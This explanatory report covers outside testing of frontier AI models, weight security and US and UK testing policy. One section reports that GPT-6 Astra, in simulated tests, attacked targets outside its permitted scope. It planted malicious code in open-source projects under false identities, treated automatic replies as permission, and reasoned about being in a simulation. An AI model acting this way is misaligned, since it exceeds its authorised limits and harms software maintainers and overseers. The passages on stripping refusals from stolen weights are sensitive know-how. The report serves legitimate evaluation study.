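# Outside testing of frontier AI models before release, protection of model weights, and staff reporting of risks

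## What is tested, what is guarded, and who may speak

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A few companies build these models. Most of them let some outsiders test a new model before its public release, spend money to protect its files from theft, and say that employees may report dangers they see at work. In July 2023, seven companies publicly committed to the White House that they would allow outside testing and protect their models' files. Promises about staff reporting came later.

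### Weights and checkpoints

A language model is a very long calculation. Text goes in as a string of numbers, the program multiplies and adds these with a fixed set of other numbers, and out comes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The fixed numbers are the model weights. They start out random. During training, a program measures how badly the model predicted the next fragment of a real text (the loss, *L*) and then shifts each weight *w* slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

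*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small step size, and ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The program repeats the step until it has processed trillions of fragments. The weights that result from months of computing and research are stored as a file of numbers.

The file of weights is large but quite portable. Developers of closed models seldom publish their weight counts, but a model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which a one-gigabit connection could transfer in about four and a half hours. To run the copy, a thief also needs suitable chips and some software, both easier to get than the weights. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet announcing the July promises, called weights "the most essential part of an AI system".

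Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training so that they can resume after a crash. These copies are called checkpoints, and security staff have to guard all of them. Some are more dangerous if stolen than the finished model, because developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in training. A checkpoint from just before that stage has most of the finished model's knowledge but refuses few dangerous requests.

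### From training to release

Training has two broad parts. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, the developer shapes the model further by having people and other programs grade its answers, giving it practice on tasks such as programming, and teaching it to decline certain requests.

The developer then often uses the model inside the company to write code and run experiments before anyone outside can buy it. This internal deployment can last weeks or months. For the public version, the developer adds safeguards such as classifiers (separate programs that scan requests and answers for, say, weapons chemistry) and staff who watch accounts for abuse. The developer may release the model in stages, to selected customers before the general public.

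An external evaluator, meaning a person or body outside the developer, can test a model at several points in its development, and the timing limits what the test can show. Testing a checkpoint from the middle of training gives the earliest warning, while the developer can still change course, but the finished model may be much stronger. Pre-release tests on a nearly finished version are more common. The US government's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave the centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This is useful because, when a model refuses to help with a pathogen, the tester learns about the refusal but not about what the model could do for someone who got round it.

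After release, anyone with an account can test the model, though only with the safeguards on. Models deployed internally are harder for outsiders to test. The 2023 commitments promised outside testing for "major public releases", so they did not cover a model that a company used only itself. Companies have since taken a broader view of the risks, at least in their written policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its most advanced models, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. That definition includes harm that occurs before a model is released. To judge such risks, an outsider needs access to the company's records and staff as well as the model, which is the argument for embedded evaluators, who work inside the company.

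Depth of access matters as much as timing. In black-box testing the evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs, as a customer would. In white-box testing the evaluator can also see the weights and the model's internal workings. Either kind of testing requires elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or further training to get the model's best performance. Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British testing body, called this the "evaluation-capability gap" and made it a research topic. A newer worry is evaluation awareness, in which a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use.

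All this makes test results better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't. An evaluator who fails to get a model to break into a computer network has only weak evidence that it can't, because somebody with more time or better tools might succeed. The British paper therefore ruled out labelling any system "safe".

### Theft, distillation and open release

When someone misuses a paid service, the company can log the request, block the answer, close the account and fix the weakness that let the request through. It can do none of this to someone running a stolen copy of the weights, because the classifiers and account monitoring run on the company's servers. The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but a thief can remove most of them with a little further training, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. The thief can also use the stolen weights to find prompts that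 defeat the refusals, then try those prompts on the company's live service. Nobody can recall the stolen copy, and if the thief passes it on, the developer may never learn how many copies exist.

Serving a stolen model to many users takes a lot of expensive hardware, and the copy becomes outdated as the original developer trains newer models. These limits would hinder a criminal gang more than a government. RAND, an American research organisation, grades developers' defences by how strong an attacker they can withstand, on a scale from SL1 to SL5.

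People often use the word "theft" for distillation too. In distillation, a rival developer sends a model a great many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The rival does not obtain the original weights. Its model has different weights and imitates the original well on the kinds of questions the rival asked, but perhaps poorly on others. Securing the weight files does not prevent distillation, because the rival needs only the model's answers. The defence is to detect and cut off accounts that ask questions in bulk. A distilled model may also lack the original's refusals if the rival did not train them in.

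In an open release, the developer publishes the weights on purpose. As with theft, anyone who gets the weights can run the model, remove its refusals and keep it permanently, but here the developer has chosen to accept this, ideally after checking what the model could do. According to the White House fact sheet, the companies agreed that weights should be released only when they intend it and have considered the security risks.

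Open release makes testing easier, because an evaluator can download the model without the developer's permission. The Chinese company Z.ai openly released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the American testing centre has since published an assessment of it. OpenAI argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. It sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in saying this. If it is right, the worst leaks would be of models that their developers never meant to publish.

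### The 2023 promises and the two institutes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI came to the White House on 21 July 2023. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints the full text of their commitments, and three of the eight items concern testing and security. The companies promised "internal and external red-teaming" (attempts by testers to make a system misbehave), with attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, and a model's ability to copy itself. They promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, which meant limiting access to people whose jobs require it, storing the weights in a secure environment and running a programme to detect insider threats (employees who might steal or leak). They also promised bounties or prizes for outsiders who find and responsibly disclose flaws.

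The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and it listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the existing models. A company some way behind the leaders could therefore release its best model ever without any obligation to have it tested by outsiders. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text of a further round in September, instead compared new models with the company's own most advanced model, which closed that gap for the companies that signed up. Neither version named anyone to check compliance. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day of the July announcement that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. OpenAI (2025) was describing its own performance when it reported "significant investments" in protecting its unreleased weights.

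Neither round had an item on employees who want to report risks. The bounties were for third parties who find flaws in a system, such as unsafe behaviour. They would not obviously cover an engineer who believes her employer skipped a test.

Governments began testing AI models that autumn. The British government hosted political leaders and AI companies at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), Rishi Sunak said that until then only the companies developing new models had tested them for safety. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) records a statement on testing backed by ten countries, the European Union and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that models are externally evaluated before and after deployment, and planned to share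 results where they could do so safely, but the statement did not require companies to submit their models.

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on the summit's second day, turning the temporary Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent body, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The founding paper argued for a state tester because outsiders could not verify the results of companies' tests on themselves, and because only governments hold the secret knowledge needed to test for some national security threats. Under the same paper, the institute is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for release decisions. By the time of an early progress report, it had 23 technical researchers, hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun pre-deployment testing.

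The American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, was announced the same week, on 1 November at the British summit, and the Department of Commerce set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to ANSI's *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium* (2023).

Both bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work "won't change". But the same announcement removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's agenda, while keeping tests for weapons and hacking. The founding paper had listed biased outputs among the things to test.

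The change in tone was sharper in Washington. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). NIST (2025) listed the change among its June 2025 announcements. The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NIST was using the new name by 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The likely cause is an executive order by President Trump to rename AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's hurry to comply.

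The centre's official tasks barely changed when it was renamed from CAISI to CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives nearly the same list as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The tasks include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations that concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's, and noted that nobody in the federal government or the companies was legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

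### Access against secrecy

Testing models, protecting their weights and reporting risks involve different people, whose jobs conflict. Developers own the models and decide who gets access. Government institutes contribute classified knowledge. Independent evaluators such as METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, contribute specialist skill and are somewhat independent of both, but they usually need the developer's goodwill to get early access to a model. Security staff want as few people as possible to have access to the weights. Employees see the most, but they also have the most to lose by reporting what they see.

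Every evaluator with access to a model is a security risk, and the size of the risk depends on the kind of access. A black-box tester never has the weights, so an intruder who steals the tester's password can use the model only until the developer notices and cuts the connection. That is still serious if the version being tested has no safeguards. White-box access can be riskier, because a copy of the weights on an evaluator's computers needs protection as good as the developer's own, which a small non-profit will struggle to provide. The developer can instead keep the weights on its own machines and let evaluators work there, but then it controls the equipment that outsiders use to check it.

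Secrecy also causes problems for readers of an evaluator's report. A developer may ask the evaluator to redact, or remove, text before publication. Some of that text would help attackers and some might only embarrass the company, but readers can't tell which kind was removed.

An insider-threat programme that records who opened which file to catch spies can also identify an engineer who took a document to a regulator. A useful warning also has to be specific. An employee who thinks her company released a model without a promised test has to name the model, the test and the date, all of which her contract may make confidential. Unless the law protects that particular disclosure, she risks losing her job by making it.

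## The UK institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

The UK institute (AISI) can test a frontier model before release only if the developer agrees, and the US government has asked to test first. In its best-known early tests, in late 2024, AISI worked with its American counterpart on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then on OpenAI's o1. The two institutes tested each model on biology, hacking and software development, and compared it with older models. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the best models available in spring 2024 could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, whereas Mythos Preview could take over a small simulated company network without human help.

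### From agreement to publication

Once a company agrees to a test, it opens a private connection to the model. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's access to OpenAI's flagship model. The testers sent requests to an address called an endpoint and could see the model's full chain of thought, the working notes that a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts.

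AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking to see what the model would attempt by itself. AISI's *Incident Report* calls such conditions "deliberately permissive", and in some tests they have included a live internet connection.

Testers can have only a few days with a model before its release. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, the next model in the series, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it in the middle of that month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. With so little time, testers have to prepare their tasks in advance.

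Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI tests hacking with 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty. In a typical task, called capture the flag, the testers hide a string of characters in a computer system and the model must exploit a weakness to read it. AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes many steps across several machines. For biology and chemistry, AISI compares models' answers to written questions with those of people who hold doctorates or have equivalent experience. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI also tests whether a model can write laboratory protocols and work out why an experiment failed.

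The next step is elicitation. A language model by itself only produces text, so the testers connect it to a program called a scaffold, which runs the model's commands on a computer and feeds back the results. They also set a budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and its size makes a large difference to the results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* allows only 2.5 million tokens per narrow task so that models can be compared across years, and it acknowledges that this understates what recent models can do. On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A larger budget or a better scaffold would probably raise the scores, so AISI's figures are minimum estimates of what a model can do on these tasks.

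Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to score because a program can compare the string the model submits with the hidden one. On a range, the testers also count how many steps of the attack the model completed. To score whether a model broke its instructions, which is harder, Souly and colleagues had language models grade the runs against detailed criteria, and people checked the grades.

The developer may see results well before the public does. OpenAI included findings from an early version of AISI's Astra test in its system card, the safety document a company publishes with a new model. AISI published its full report, based on an improved test, on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch. AISI's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra became public on 1 December, about two weeks after that model's release. The prime minister had seen them shortly before, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka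 modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber.

In safeguard testing, which is separate from capability testing, the testers leave the model's protections on and act like people determined to misuse it. They record whether they get a prohibited answer, how much work it takes, and whether the same approach works on other questions. The developer can then fix any weakness they find and let them try again. A model can score very badly on a capability test and still have weak safeguards, or score well and have strong ones, so neither test can replace the other.

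### Three simulated networks

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial machinery.

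AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model and reported in May that this checkpoint had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 (Digital Watch had earlier reported AISI's count as 2 of 10). AISI said its estimates can change with later versions of a model, even without a new release. A pre-release test of one checkpoint may therefore understate the capabilities of the version that customers get under the same name.

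Both ranges contain weaknesses that AISI planted. AISI also spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the American security company SpecterOps, and did not plant a way in. It simulates a company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists its protections, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that guards individual machines. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on computer security, helped to review the design. The model starts on a machine connected to the network, without a login, and has to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password in the research division. The testers tell it the objective but give it no guidance on how to reach it.

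Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* recounts that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in tokens, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

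### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are few. Suppose a model has a fixed true success rate *p* on a range and its attempts are independent. The chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* attempts is then

*P*(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* attempts succeed. A 95% confidence interval can be read off this formula by asking which values of *p* are compatible with the result. For 3 successes in 10, a true rate of 6.7% would give three or more successes only 2.5% of the time. A true rate of 65% would give three or fewer about 2.5% of the time. Anything in between remains plausible, so "3 of 10" means a success rate somewhere between 7% and 65%.

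| Model | Range | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, May count | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
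| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The jump from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence that the newer Mythos checkpoint was better. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for counts this small, gives about a 37% chance of a gap at least this wide if the two checkpoints were equally good. The newer one probably was better, though, since it also finished Cooling Tower.

Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the gap on Zero Energy. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, two equally good models would split this cleanly, with twelve successes for one and three failures for the other, only once in 455 times by chance.

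These intervals cover only the chance variation between repeated attempts on the same network. Running GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy another hundred times would narrow its interval but show almost nothing about how the model performs on a different company's network. AISI needs more ranges to measure that. The narrow tasks in its May post have the same problem, because the estimates for the longest work rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

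### A network without defenders

The Last Ones has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a very noisy attacker gets the same score as a careful one. The range does show that a model can find weaknesses, keep track of what it has learned and carry a long attack through to the end. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access to them. The test could not measure whether the model could stay unnoticed, or carry on after a defender had locked a stolen account or disconnected a machine.

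Zero Energy's machines ran automated protection, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. In a median GPT-6.2 run, a security team would have had more than 15 hours to notice the intrusion. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if the defenders react in time.

Zero Energy was also easier than AISI had meant it to be. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. One of the Windows protections for stored passwords was off because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. This makes the perfect scores less impressive, but real networks also have weaknesses that AISI left out, such as old forgotten systems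 and employees whom an attacker can trick. The NCSC judged it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Haigh said the test did not prove that the models could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

Sceptics of the alarm over Mythos Preview argue that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many hacking benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathered the public evidence on Mythos Preview. This is a fair point against the most dramatic predictions, but it is weaker evidence about what the models can do. The public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards and many targets have defenders, and either could explain why there was no catastrophe.

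For its tests, AISI turned off protections, including classifiers, that ordinary users can't switch off. The results are still relevant because someone running an open model faces no such classifiers, and open models are not far behind. AISI found one that trailed the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months. The NCSC expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

### GPT-6 Astra and targets outside its instructions

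The ranges measure whether a model can carry out an attack its testers asked for. In September, AISI reported on whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets it had not been asked to attack. This concern arose from incidents earlier in the summer, when AI agents in hacking tests had targeted outside organisations.

This time AISI used another language model, mostly Claude Opus 5, to simulate the computers, the websites and the people Astra tried to contact, so no command reached a real system. A typical run opened with a summary of a long, failed attempt at a hard hacking challenge, like the summaries an agent writes for itself when its working memory fills up. The instructions named certain parts of a network as permitted targets, but the internet also appeared to be reachable, as if by accident. AISI had a language model write 100 such scenarios and ran each five times.

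In the worst runs, Astra identified open-source software that its target used and tried to plant malicious code in that software through its maintainers, a method known as a supply-chain attack. Astra researched a maintainer, wrote the code, created a false identity and submitted the code under a misleading description. It sometimes sent harmless contributions first.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Many runs ended while the model was stuck creating an account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

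Roughly 500 runs give a much more precise estimate than ten. If all the runs were independent, the interval around 29.2% would be about 25% to 33%. But five runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results, so the runs are not quite independent. If all five always ended the same way, AISI would have only 100 independent observations, and the interval would widen to about 20% to 38%, still well above Sol's rate.

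GPT-5.5's zero is weaker evidence because AISI ran that model on fewer scenarios. If a model misbehaves at a true rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs show no misbehaviour is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*. A true rate near 1% is therefore still possible after 300 clean runs, and a rate of 26% is possible after ten. At a rate of 1%, a million similar tasks would lead to about 10,000 attacks.

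None of these rates is a forecast for ordinary use, because the model that wrote the scenarios had guidance on what tends to bring out this behaviour. The rates also depended on the wording of the instructions. On the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often, it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. After the testers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 (8%, with an interval of about 2% to 20%). The added sentence prevented most of the attacks, but not reliably enough for a company to depend on it.

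In 82% of the runs on those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific. It always got the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its chain of thought that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking first seems like an improvement, but it prevents little harm if a model treats an automatic reply as approval.

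The main doubt about the test is that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. It often discussed this in its chain of thought, sometimes correctly spotting errors and sometimes citing them as a reason an attack would be acceptable. It was also wrong at times, and once called a file's fingerprint fake for having 63 characters when it had 64. Souly and colleagues think such reasoning may explain part of the rise from older models to Astra, but don't claim to know how much. They add that Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and that it was breaking its instructions in either case.

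OpenAI judged Astra more favourably than AISI did. Its system card describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by a software security company, gives the counts behind part of this claim. In a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra was flagged 34 times for more serious misbehaviour and Sol 73 times. Both findings can be true because OpenAI's simulation resembled its staff's everyday work, where serious misbehaviour is rare, while AISI tested what a blocked agent did when it had one forbidden way forward. OpenAI's figure is more relevant to a buyer who wants help with ordinary code, and AISI's result is more relevant to someone planning to leave Astra alone for days on a hard security problem.

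### Effects on releases and safeguards

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had fixed weaknesses in their safeguards after British and American government testers reported them. Examples of a test stopping or delaying a release are harder to find. OpenAI already had AISI's early findings on Astra's supply-chain attacks when it launched the model. It also rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level on its own scale, but it attributes that rating to its own investigation. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start an initiative of more than $100 million to secure important software. It announced the initiative with the model, before AISI had published anything about Mythos Preview.

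After the Zero Energy results, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, that the public version had stricter safeguards against risky hacking requests, and that wider access required extra vetting, TRT Haber reports. In the reported reply, OpenAI did not attribute the safeguards or the vetting to AISI's test. The testers had deliberately switched safeguards off, so a difference between their version and the public one does not show that the test changed anything.

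The December result had its clearest effect on advice to possible victims. The NCSC told British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to install security updates within hours on systems exposed to the internet, and to take offline any exposed systems they could not update or monitor.

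## The US testing agreements and Executive Order 14409

Since 2024, AI companies have signed voluntary testing agreements with CAISSI, the American testing centre (called CAISI until autumn 2026). On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which added a second route. The order covers only models with strong hacking abilities, and it gives the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks.

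### Agreements with five companies

The centre announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Under Trump it renegotiated both agreements to fit his administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST described the terms in general language. The centre can test models before release, often with safeguards reduced, assess them again afterwards and do research with the companies. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters when a test would reveal a secret, such as a weakness in a military system. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the centre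 convenes. They can help with questions that a computer scientist may not be able to answer, such as whether a model's answer about a nerve agent would work.

The centre had counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month if all of them came after the first agreements. The count includes tests done before and after release. Some evaluations led OpenAI and Anthropic to make changes, but NIST did not say how many of the total led to changes at any company.

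### The text of the order

Much of the order concerns defence against hackers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 2 gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. It also called for a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 July as the deadline for the clearinghouse. The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July and named it GOLD EAGLE. Section 4 tells the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

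Section 3 deals with new models. It gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things.

Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests that measures models' "advanced cyber capabilities" on a common scale. The agencies must also set a threshold on that scale, and any model above it becomes a "covered frontier model". Cyber capability is the only criterion, so a model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The government would have to test that model under the CAISI agreements instead.

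The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director (the president's adviser on computer security), the president's science and technology assistant, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and others from the Department of War. NIST, the parent body of CAISI, is consulted on the design of the process but is not listed among those consulted on the determination. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), highlighted the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST.

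Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework that lets developers do three things:

- ask the government, while a model is still in development, whether it meets the definition;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insider theft;
- choose, together with the government, the trusted partners who will get early access.

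The 30 days therefore run up to the release to trusted partners, and the public release may come much later.

Under clause (c), section 3 cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, used such a power ten days after Trump signed the order. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The advocacy group Protect Democracy describes the episode in a court brief, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), and says the bureau had never used this authority to control access to a model. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June.

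SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that the original draft of the order asked developers for access up to 90 days before release, longer than in the signed version. It is unclear which draft that was. Politico published a leaked text on 22 May, and an editor's note to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the signed order nearly identical to it. Either the 90-day figure came from a still earlier draft, or it was one of the few things that changed.

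The difference between 90 days and 30 would have mattered a good deal to the companies. A 90-day review of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, would have had to start in August, before GPT-6 Astra was on sale. Thirty days still gives a tester far more time than the four days the British institute had with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### A model's path through the timetable

Suppose a company is training a model that it wants to give to selected banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 29 March.

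In December, the company notices that a checkpoint is unusually good at finding software flaws and asks the government whether the model meets the definition. Government testers run the secret benchmark. The order sets no deadline for their answer, so a slow reply could use up some of the time meant for the review. The order also has no provision for a model that improves after the test, as Mythos Preview apparently did between two British tests.

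If the model scores below the threshold, the company has nothing further to do under the order. CAISI can still test the model for biological or chemical risks under its separate agreement with the company.

If the model is over the threshold, the company can give the government access as early as 30 January, 30 days before the partners get it. Officials might use February to look for flaws in federal networks and have them repaired. Meanwhile, the company and the government agree on which banks and power companies will get access next. Those partners get the model on 1 March and can use it on their own systems for four weeks before it becomes available to anyone with an account. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for this stage, so the company chose the four weeks itself.

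Suppose that on 20 February the testers find that the model can break into a widely used type of router. They can tell the company and ask it to wait, but Section 3 gives them no power to insist, so the company could keep to its release date. It would know, though, that the government had other powers, and that Anthropic had once had 90 minutes to respond to one of them. According to Protect Democracy's brief, OpenAI received a request of this kind in June 2026 and, without a public order, agreed to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted.

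### A framework that few people have read

The actual timetable may include further steps, because the government has not published the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that, according to a White House official, the White House had met its deadline and talks on next steps were under way. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) gives the completion date as 1 August and says the framework applies to certain closed models. If so, it does not cover open models, however good they become at hacking.

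Protect Democracy asked four agencies in August for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. It sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. Two weeks later, the government released 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found nearly all the useful content blacked out. He learned little more than that two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

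There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the tasks and the threshold could tune a model to score just below it and avoid the review. A published list of the attacks that most worry the NSA would also help foreign hackers. The case for making the scheme voluntary is that officials can revise a voluntary arrangement quickly when a new model turns out to have an unexpected ability, whereas revising a binding rule can take years. The order's opening section makes speed a goal, promising rapid deployment and rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

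These arguments apply better to the benchmark than to the rest of the scheme. Protect Democracy points out in its brief that clause (a) makes the benchmarking classified, but clause (b), on early access and trusted partners, has no such provision. The companies taking part presumably know the terms already. Publishing the length of the review or the criteria for becoming a trusted partner would let a rejected bank find out why it was turned down, and let a competitor check that it was getting the same treatment, without helping anyone cheat on a hacking test. Protect Democracy also doubts that the scheme is voluntary in practice, and the June directive to Anthropic gives some grounds for that doubt.

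### The NSA director's two jobs

Mingyan Liu's article *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model will fall below it, and no outside expert will have seen enough to notice the mistake. An official who chose the threshold also has an incentive to defend it.

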